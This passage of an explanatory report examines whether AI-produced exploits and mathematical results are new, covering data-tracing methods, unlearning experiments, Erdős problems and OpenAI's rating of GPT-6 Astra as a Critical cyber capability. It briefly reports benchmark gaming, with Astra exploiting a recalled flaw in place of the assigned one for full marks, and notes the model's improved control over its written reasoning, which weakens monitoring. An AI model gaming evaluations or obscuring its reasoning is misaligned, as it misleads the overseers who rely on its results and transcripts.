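| In the training data | 0.10 and 0.05 | −2.65 |
| Not in the data, with unusual words | 0.01 and 0.002 | −5.41 |
| Not in the data, with common words | 0.20 and 0.10 | −1.96 |

If the tester counts every score above −4 as a sign of membership, the test gets the first two right and the third wrong. This kind of error also occurs in practice. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to classify unseen text as training data when the text consists of common words. Standard code is full of stock phrases, so it seems likely to cause the same problem.

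Researchers usually measure these tests by their AUC, the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K%. Their training texts were Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and their new texts were pages from 2023 onwards, so a test could tell them apart by recognising the period. When Shi and colleagues paraphrased the pages, the AUC fell by at most 0.02, which fits this explanation because paraphrasing changed the exact words that the model might have memorised.

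In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) removed the difference in dates by holding back examples at random. They put a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model through three stages of post-training on more than 2.5 million examples, and at each stage they held back 250 examples for each of four kinds of task. They then tried to distinguish the held-back examples from those the model had trained on. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.514, and the best of 12 methods had 0.529. They also tried simple classifiers that used only the texts, not the model, and the best of these averaged about the same, 0.52 to 0.53.

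The tests did sometimes detect a signal. The best method scored 0.618 on question-answering examples from the first stage, which would very rarely happen by chance with 250 examples on each side. But this result is too weak to support a conclusion about a single document, which a dispute about an exploit's origin would require.

More computing power helps only up to a point. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small models on different random subsets of the same web text, so they could compare how predictable a text was to models that had and hadn't trained on it. But the AUC stayed below 0.7 when each model saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, and was only 0.553 for their largest model, which had about a billion parameters. In another experiment,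 the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a smaller model went through half as much text twice. A famous exploit copied across many websites should therefore be easier to detect than an obscure forum post, which is more likely to mislead a panel of specialists.

Many researchers still evaluate new tests on data split by date. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), for example, uses Shi and colleagues' Wikipedia pages, though it also adds a harder benchmark in which both groups of text come from the same sources.

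Even a perfect membership test would have two limits. It could check only texts the tester already had, so it couldn't find an unknown source. And a positive result would show only that the text was in the training data, not that the model used it to produce the output.

### Estimating the effect of one document

Influence functions are meant to answer that last question. They estimate how a model's output would have changed if one document had been missing from the training data, without repeating the training. The estimate is

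Δ*f* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *n* is the number of training documents. The loss *L*(*z*, *θ*) measures how badly the model predicts document *z*, and *f* measures the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular exploit.

The rightmost term, ∇*L*, describes how document *z* pushed on each parameter during training. *H* describes how sharply the average loss curves around the final parameters, and multiplying by its inverse converts the removal of that push into a shift in the parameters. ∇*f* then gives the effect of that shift on the output. A large negative Δ*f* means that without the document, the model would have been much less likely to write the exploit.

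A small example shows that the formula is approximate. Suppose the model is a single number fitted by least squares to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The best fit is their average, 4. With the loss ½(*θ* − *z*)², *H* is 1, and the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the average by (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2. The true change is −1.5, because the remaining numbers average 2.5.

The formula is much harder to apply to a language model. It assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which is only roughly true. *H* has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need the model's parameters and the training data. In 2025, Liu and colleagues called influence functions intractable for trillions of training tokens, which is why OLMoTrace looks for matching words instead.

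Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that models reason by drawing on procedural knowledge in the training data, meaning knowledge of how to do something. This is an early result. If it also holds for exploits, asking which document an exploit came from may be the wrong question, because the model may have learned the steps from many documents, none of which describes the exploit's target or result.

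Influence functions work badly when many documents teach the same technique. If a thousand documents teach it, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets an influence score near zero. Yet the model might be unable to produce the technique if all thousand were removed. A low score for every document therefore doesn't show that the model invented the technique.

Later work, including *TRAK* (2023) and *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), has mostly concentrated on scale and on facts. *TRAK* tests its tracing method by training a model further on a set of abstracts, picking out the facts that the model gets right only afterwards, and checking whether the method retrieves the abstracts that state those facts. A similar test for techniques would be much harder to build, because it is less obvious which documents teach a technique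 than which ones state a fact, and someone would have to decide that first.

### Making a model forget and reinvent

Researchers can also test how training data affect a model by changing the data, most simply by adding to them. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those questions, and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points when they mixed in reworded questions at a rate of about four in 10,000, roughly the rate of duplicates they had found in Olmo's data. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise. Training data can thus improve a model's performance on a question without containing the answer or a reworded copy of the question, and a search for the question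 would not find such data.

Removing an idea from the training data tests invention more directly, but retraining a large model from scratch without it is very expensive. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, instead used unlearning, which means training an existing model further until it no longer reveals a piece of knowledge. They chose 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

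For each algorithm, the researchers rewarded the model for readable answers that disclosed nothing about that algorithm. They then gave the model a programming problem with a time limit meant to rule out any slower method. The model could run code, and after a failed submission the same model acted as a reviewer and commented on what had gone wrong. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint and a step-by-step description.

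| Model | Success without a hint | With a general hint | With step-by-step hints | Algorithms recovered without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 10 of 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 6 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 11 of 20 |

There were nine algorithms that no model recovered without a hint, although the two thinking models (the first and third in the table) had solved almost all the problems before unlearning. The models mostly recovered the easier algorithms. They never found Strassen's method of multiplying matrices, for instance, or Moore's voting method, which picks out the majority item in a list. Moore's method takes only a few lines of code but depends on a trick that is hard to guess.

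The models may have invented less than their successes suggest. Unlearning can leave traces, so Zhao and colleagues questioned each model about the algorithm it was supposed to have forgotten. Dijkstra's algorithm had the lowest forgetting rate in all three models, between 72% and 82%. The thinking models "reinvented" it in 55.5% and 88.3% of attempts, but some of that was probably recall. Recall is a less likely explanation for Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Qwen3-4B-Thinking showed no knowledge of it when questioned and still recovered it in 96.1% of attempts.

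The failures are just as hard to interpret, because unlearning can damage other abilities. After Gemma unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns tasks to workers at the lowest cost, its score fell from 82.2 to 53.3 on a competition mathematics test and from 71.8 to 51.9 on a programming test. Gemma may have failed to reinvent the algorithm partly because unlearning had made it a weaker model overall. Zhao and colleagues point out that step-by-step hints restored much of the lost performance, so the models could still write the code. But carrying out a described method is easier than thinking of one, and unlearning could have done more harm to the ability to think of methods.

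For this reason I don't accept their suggestion that the success rate after unlearning is an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent. It would be an upper bound if leftover knowledge were the only source of error. A model that fails 128 times may also still be able to do the task, because its true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. At that rate, a search with a thousand attempts, like Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, would very probably succeed. The models tested are also far smaller than those that build browser exploits, and Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings hold for larger models.

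Feedback helped Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeed more often but didn't lead to more inventions. Its average success rate was 20.5% without a reviewer, 30.1% when it reviewed its own work, and 36.6% when a stronger model did, and it recovered ten algorithms in each case. The reviewer helped the model persist with ideas it could already come up with.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a milder intervention on four thinking models, two of them larger. They left the models' knowledge intact but blocked tokens associated with the algorithm's name, and average success fell by 23.2 percentage points. So the models often seem to retrieve an algorithm by naming it first, and a model that can't name a technique may fail to use it even if it was in the training data.

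### Models that have read only old texts

Training a model from scratch on old texts avoids the traces of removed knowledge that unlearning can leave. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They propose testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computing machine Turing described in 1936, but have not reported results for that test.

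Levine and colleagues tested models trained on the old texts on programming, which nobody could have read about in 1930. They showed the models a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new functions, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than equivalent models trained on the web, but they solved some problems and improved with scale. Every correct solution was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. The researchers think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions, but it might also be a lucky edit, given 100 attempts and so few symbols to change.

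In principle, this is the cleanest design, provided that nothing recent gets into the data. Levine and colleagues describe their models as free of contamination "by construction", but their report shows that some recent text did get in. An earlier version had learned about Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Recent text can enter the data when old books are reprinted with modern introductions or when libraries record wrong dates. Post-training was another possible source of contamination, because they used current Claude models to judge the old-text model's answers and to hold practice conversations with it.

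In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went further to close these channels. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. For post-training, they took the answers from old documents and rejected any answer containing a word that wasn't in the source passage, apart from a short list of function words. However, they used Claude to write some of the questions, which people then checked for modern knowledge.

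Models trained with a clean cutoff are weak. On ARC-Easy, a test of simple school science where guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8%, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 77.4%. If TypewriterLM or talkie fails to reinvent something, the most likely reason is its low general ability.

Researchers also can't confirm a cutoff by testing the model. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a small model on 12,262 Chinese books that appeared to date from before 1840. An audit of the books found later material, but none of Liu's tests on the model revealed it. Relative to a modern model, accounts of events after 1840 were about 1.38 times as surprising to Liu's model as accounts of events up to 1820, which is what a successful cutoff would look like. The ratio also depended on which sources were in the data. In a smaller version, adding later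 court records reduced it from 1.33 to 1.16. A document may therefore have been in the training data even if the model appears ignorant of it.

None of these removal or old-text experiments tests a security technique, and a model with a 1930 training cutoff can't be asked to exploit software. A security version would need a technique with a known first publication date and a model whose training data end before it. Luo and colleagues cite families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, built mainly for research on financial forecasting. The largest has 4 billion parameters and is probably too small to build a serious exploit.

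### When the developer keeps the data secret

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of the models with the most impressive exploits, so only the developers can use text search or influence functions. Outsiders can't run some membership tests either, because these need more of the model's probabilities than a commercial service provides. Min-K%++, the best method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, needs the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary at each step.

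Outsiders can still search public collections, although a search that finds nothing tells them little about a developer's private, synthetic or user data.

Researchers can also ask a model whether it recognises a possible source. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system for proposing research ideas, questioned five models about ten recent papers each, and no model recognised any of the 50. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't prove that the models had never seen them. A model may use an idea without being able to name its source, and Liu's model gave no sign of material that was certainly in its training data.

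Dates are somewhat more reliable evidence. When a developer hasn't stated a training cutoff, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the model's release date, since a paper published later can't have been in that version's training data. This discards some usable cases but avoids relying on the developer's account. Like any date-based test, it can rule out a particular document as a source, but not the older ideas in it.

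The most useful step would be for developers to search their own data. Liu and colleagues have released the core of OLMoTrace and say that it works for any model whose provider has the full training data. Their index of 4.6 trillion tokens is stored on 40 terabytes of disks, so at the same ratio an index of 10 trillion tokens would need about 90 terabytes. That is a trivial expense for a company that can afford to train a model on so much text. An outside evaluator could submit the text of an exploit and descriptions of its technique, and receive the matching passages in confidence. To check that the index was complete, the evaluator could also search for pages that the developer admits using.

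Such a search would still miss reworded ideas unless the developer also searched by meaning. It would have to cover records of the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, too.

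## What do results in mathematics and cryptography show about claims of novelty?

Outsiders can't easily check whether an exploit is new, because model developers keep most of their training data secret and security researchers keep many exploit techniques secret. Claims of novelty are easier to test in mathematics, because people publish lists of unsolved problems, specialists usually know what others have tried, and a computer can check many of the answers. If a model solves a famous problem that everyone believed to be open, its training data probably didn't contain a solution it could recall.

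The check is most reliable for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that people still have to examine the formal statement itself. If the problem was translated carelessly, a proof can pass without solving the original, much as an agent can capture a flag without exploiting the target. A proof copied from an old journal would also pass, because Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not where it came from.

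### Ten problems that were not open

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website in 2023. Epoch AI counts 1,217 problems there, of which 652 remain unsolved.

On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke then reported solutions to ten problems that had been "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5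 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem.

In the newspaper column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) accuses the model of regurgitating other people's answers as its own. That seems unfair, since Bubeck's post had credited the earlier solution. The mistake arose when people retold the story and changed "listed as open" to "unsolved". Bloom's list and a tester's statement that software has "no known vulnerabilities" both reflect what particular people have seen.

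### How mathematicians now keep score

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public page that records what AI tools contributed to each Erdős problem. A few months after the episode, Scientific American reported that the tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved", mostly by searching the literature. In many cases the models had combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. The magazine also reported that in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof for a previously unsolved problem with little human input.

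Tao's announcement about problem 728 shows how much a careful claim has to specify. Tao wrote that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt, and in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it. As far as the community knew, the result was not in the literature, although they had found similar results with similar proofs. Tao also noted that someone had later found a solution in the literature for most of the problems AI had solved earlier. Given that record, a claim of novelty made on the day of the discovery deserves much more doubt than one that has survived months of searching.

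Problem 1196 is a better candidate for a new method. GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solved it in about 80 minutes. Nature reports that people who had tried the problem began by translating it into the language of probability, whereas the model kept the original language and still arrived at an implicit link between numbers and probability. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, Tao calls this a previously undescribed connection between two areas of mathematics, which could matter well beyond this problem. In Boden's terms, the model produced something historically new through combination. Tao's judgement is convincing because he could compare the proof with earlier attempts and identify what was different.

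Announced solutions are also a selected sample, since companies rarely publicise the problems their models failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids this by fixing the problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026, and five AI systems tried to resolve them in Lean without help, each with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the problems (3%).

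### Two results that nobody could have looked up

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes 2^*n* steps. People had found faster methods, but their running times still grew exponentially. The hypothesis was that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, so exponential growth is unavoidable.

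Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*), apart from a much smaller factor. The ratio of that exponent to *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*, but it shrinks very slowly. If the unknown constant is set to 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the ratio is 0.97 for a million switches and 0.16 for 2^6000. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that no algorithm of a broad family like Anthropic's would gain anything on general 3-SAT below roughly 2^6000 switches. Nobody will ever confirm the result by running the algorithm, so it can be checked only through its proof, and both companies' proofs have Lean versions.

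An earlier refutation would have been very hard to overlook. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, write that hundreds if not thousands of published results rest on the hypothesis. OpenAI also had its proof examined by a group that included Impagliazzo and Paturi, who would surely have known of any earlier refutation. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and the group produced a clearer one before publication.

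Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Someone presumably still chose the problem, and asking a model to refute a hypothesis that most of a field relies on is something of a hint, though a much smaller one than naming a file and a type of flaw.

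The Riemann hypothesis had been open even longer, for nearly 170 years. It is a conjecture about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The division of labour is less clear than for 3-SAT. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A mathematician's guidance can include the decisive idea, so the proof is stronger evidence of what the two could do together than of what the model could do alone.

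An earlier and much smaller result about the same function is more informative on that point. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound. Sumner's persistence clearly mattered, but he probably contributed no mathematics.

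### Were the methods new as well?

Specialists quickly simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports another a month later. This suggests that the central idea was within reach of existing tools, as does the fact that two companies' models refuted the hypothesis in the same month. However, simplifying a proof is far easier than finding it, and the tools had been available for years without anyone combining them.

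Another of OpenAI's results concerns how quickly computers can multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), and a specialist has separated the new from the old in some detail. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) says the improved bounds came from a careful search for cases to which some general lemmas apply. It calls the lemmas themselves the main conceptual breakthrough because they give new general methods. This is about as direct an expert statement as exists that a model has produced a new technique.

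The same paper says that OpenAI's preprints attribute ideas poorly, and explains how the proofs relate to previous work. Its author had already conjectured part of the result but failed to prove it, despite several attempts, computer experiments and consultations with AI models. Those consultations could in principle end up in a later model's training data, though nothing suggests that they did here.

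A third case includes something close to a controlled experiment. An unreleased Anthropic model found faster algorithms for several problems, including finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Many specialists had thought speedups this large were impossible. One of the people who wrote up the proof recognised the approach, which was in a student's unpublished notes from March 2023. The student wrote the notes after the two of them had tried the approach on a few mathematical objects without success.

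The specialist then gave those notes and two published papers to two public Claude models and told them not to use the internet. With the notes, each model had one run and disproved the first set of conjectures in less than half an hour. Without them, both models failed in three tries each. If the notes made no difference, a split like this would happen by chance about one time in 28. Eight runs are very few, and every prompt also told the models which objects to try. Still, the public models evidently needed the idea in the notes, while the unreleased model appears to have found it without them. The idea was not in the public record, but people had already thought of it, as with the Chrome exploit whose route two experts had privately rejected.

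### A new answer from an old method

RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product alone. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. Before September 2026, the largest one anyone had publicly factored was RSA-250, in 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was then broken twice in 16 days.

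Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260 on 3 September. Anyone could confirm the factor with one division, but that didn't show how Lu had found it. He mentioned only "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* concluded that he had seemingly not used AI. kjfriedo later credited AI agents and graphics processors in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*.

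The method used to factor the larger number, which has 896 bits, is public. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors and says he found them with Claude. technews (2026), in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, reports that Claude adapted CADO-NFS, an existing factoring program, to run on graphics processors, and managed low-priority jobs on up to 2,048 of them for ten days. The job used about 30 processor-years, or around 1,100 processors on average. SciTechDaily reports that the team behind the 2020 record also used CADO-NFS, and Weis said the new work did not meaningfully speed up the underlying algorithm. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring site, calls the year's records "faster engineering, not a math break".

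So the factors were new to the public record but the method was largely known, as is usual when a model finds a zero-day of a familiar type. The result still mattered. Weis concluded that 1024-bit keys, which some old systems use, are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors.

Google DeepMind's agents have a somewhat better claim to a new method. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents and cryptographers found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit keys cheaper. Because they worked together, we can't tell from the result alone who had the ideas.

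### What models do on ordinary research

Results on famous problems are a poor guide to how models usually behave. In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to settle for their first attempt.

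This is compatible with the results in mathematics. A model working on 3-SAT can keep discarding ideas until it can prove that one works, and Claude discarded 650 in its first attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. An open-ended research task has no such check, so the model gets no signal that its first, conventional idea isn't good enough. If that explanation is right, models will produce new methods mainly where success is easy to verify and they can make many failed attempts.

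### From theorems to exploits

Exploit development fits that description, because a program can check whether an exploit works and companies already pay for thousands of attempts. The results in mathematics therefore make it more plausible that models have devised undocumented exploit techniques, such as the ten that OpenAI reports from its Linux run. They also refute the claim that a language model can only reproduce results in its training data. But they don't show that any particular exploit technique is new, and the strongest mathematical results came from unreleased models.

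The evidence about prior art carries over to exploit techniques much less well. Mathematicians get credit for publishing first, so a solution to a famous problem rarely stays secret. People who find an exploit technique may earn more by selling it or using it quietly, and security has no equivalent of Bloom's list that could mark a technique as "open". Even in mathematics, with that list and an incentive to publish, ten solved problems were mistaken for unsolved ones. Failure to find prior art should therefore count for less for an exploit technique than for a mathematical solution, at least as evidence that it is new to the world and not just to the model.

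The larger obstacle is that outsiders can't read the exploits. OpenAI's full proof was public, so O'Donnell could rewrite it within days and the matrix specialist could trace its lemmas to earlier work. Without the full details of OpenAI's ten Linux techniques, specialists can't do for them what Tao did for problem 1196.

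## How do evaluators establish and report that a capability is novel?

Tao could judge the proof of Erdős problem 1196 because he could read it and compare it with earlier attempts. Few people can read a model's exploits in full, and most of them work for the company that trained the model or test it with the company's permission. Their verdict affects who gets the credit, and it can also affect how a model is developed and released, because some AI companies use the word "novel" in their rules for both.

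### Novelty in the risk thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of every severity, and write working exploits for them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. The High level covers models that automate attacks or the discovery of useful flaws, and it does not require novelty.

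OpenAI says that novel operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Its examples are new zero-days, which are flaws, and new methods of command-and-control, which are techniques for directing machines that an attacker has already taken over. A "strategy" sounds more like a chain of steps. The threshold doesn't specify how far a strategy must differ from documented ones, or whether it must be new to the world or only to the model. OpenAI's explanation suggests that novelty depends on whether defenders could have expected the strategy. If so, an obscure trick that the model recalled from a forgotten forum post should count too.

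Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Other companies have attached less weight to novelty. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, but it listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, with the discovery of novel zero-day exploit chains as one example. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind considered how much a model helps people carry out high-impact attacks, so a model could cross the threshold using only documented techniques.

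### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that on 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also rewriting its safety framework.

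OpenAI changed its wording slightly between the two September documents. The first says Astra can find unknown flaws and "develop ways to exploit them". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says it can "develop new ways to exploit them". The added "new" may mean little, since any exploit for an unknown flaw is new in some sense. But readers could easily take it as a claim about techniques, and the card's cybersecurity section doesn't identify any technique as new. Both summaries follow the first of the two conditions, which requires zero-days. AISI's later result on Zero Energy is closer to the second, because the models received only an objective.

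Finding zero-days is not enough for a Critical rating. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) credited GPT-5.6-Cyber with finding two unknown flaws in V8 that could be chained, at least five flaws in a mobile operating system and over 400 in an operating-system kernel, but OpenAI still rated the model High. The difference must be how many hardened systems a model can defeat or how little help it needs, and OpenAI has not published a number for either.

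The evidence for Astra's rating began with benchmarks, including a score of 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. Four months earlier, no public model using the standard harness had exploited any of the benchmark's 41 flaws to run its own code. OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's score. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead. This presumably earned full marks, because ExploitBench awards them if any attempt ends with the agent running its own code.

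OpenAI could spot this case because the model drew on a specific, identifiable flaw. Recall of a general technique would be much harder to spot. Transcripts may also be becoming less informative, since the system card reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the content of its written reasoning.

To reduce the risk of recall, OpenAI built a private version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the tests. These results are better evidence of novelty than the perfect score, though some fixes may have been public before the official disclosures.

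OpenAI also compared the two models on 22 pieces of software similar to those it uses internally. Astra broke into ten and Sol into one, a difference that chance would produce about four times in a thousand. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Comparisons like this can show that an ability is new to a company's models, but not that a method is new to the world. A newer model may also have learned from more material. Some tests don't measure novelty. For example, one of OpenAI's internal evaluations gives points for severe, usable flaws whether they are novel or known.

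OpenAI uses a different approach for biology, where the Critical threshold also mentions a "novel threat vector". Three of its four current tests require a model to predict unpublished laboratory results, which it can't simply remember. GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional limits on all four. A high score on the three prediction tests would be good evidence that a model wasn't relying on recall, but would show skill at prediction rather than invention.

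### What the supervising experts could do

OpenAI's staff also had Astra attack current software, including a browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they could not offer knowledge or ideas, or steer the research. These rules address human help more directly than most published accounts of discoveries, which contain little detail about what each person contributed.

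However, the model had access to the web and could run up to 64 subagents (helpers that work on parts of the task). It could have found techniques online, but not the zero-days, because nobody had published reports of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model found the zero-days itself, but weak evidence about where its techniques came from. Irregular's outside tests had no public internet access, so the model couldn't look up techniques there, though it could still have recalled them from training.

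Astra's first browser exploit took 29 hours, and the experts then realised that the build it targeted lacked some of the released product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. Without the experts' check, OpenAI might have reported a success against a weaker target than it intended.

The accounts of the operating-system test differ. *Path to Astra* describes the model combining several vulnerabilities into a chain. According to the system card, the model found several vulnerabilities and used one to finish the exploit. If the system card is right, the model found new vulnerabilities but didn't produce a new chain of them.

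Maintainers can confirm that such flaws were real and not already reported, but that doesn't confirm anything about the techniques.

### What experts find when they look for copying

Claims that a technique is novel depend mostly on expert judgement, and what experts notice depends on their instructions. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to compare 50 AI-written research documents with existing work. The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) paraphrased an earlier method or borrowed significantly from one. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the researchers who wrote the earlier papers, which makes it less likely that the experts found copying merely because they had been told to look for it.

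Reviewers without that instruction can reach a very different verdict. In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts who didn't know who had written each idea rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. The two studies are compatible, because an idea can seem original to a specialist who hasn't looked for its source. But because the studies were separate, comparing them doesn't show how much difference the instruction makes.

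Someone reviewing an exploit has more to check than whether it is new, such as whether it works and whether it uses the intended flaw. The published tasks of OpenAI's Linux reviewers did not include a search for prior art, so these reviewers are more like the experts in the 2024 study than those in Gupta and Pruthi's. Someone at OpenAI must have compared the exploits with known techniques to classify ten as new, but we can't tell from that how thoroughly they searched for precedents.

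The 24% rate can't be applied to exploits, because it comes from only 50 documents, all research proposals from older models, and the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. But it can illustrate how such errors would affect OpenAI's claim. If each of the ten techniques independently had a 24% chance of an overlooked precedent, two or three would probably be old, and the chance that all ten were new would be only about 6%. The chance that none was new would be less than one in a million. That last figure is too optimistic, because one team's oversights are likely to be related, but the claim that at least one technique is new is still much safer than the claim that all ten are.

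### Three claims compared

The three best-known claims about undocumented techniques or routes differ in what they assert and in how much an outsider can check.

| | OpenAI's ten techniques | ExploitBench's rejected path | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty claimed | Ten or more new exploitation techniques | One technique with no public description | Routes that the designers had not planted, found through "original" research |
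| Who judged it | OpenAI, which built the model and ran the search | Lee, who helped design the benchmark | AISI, which built the range with help from SpecterOps |
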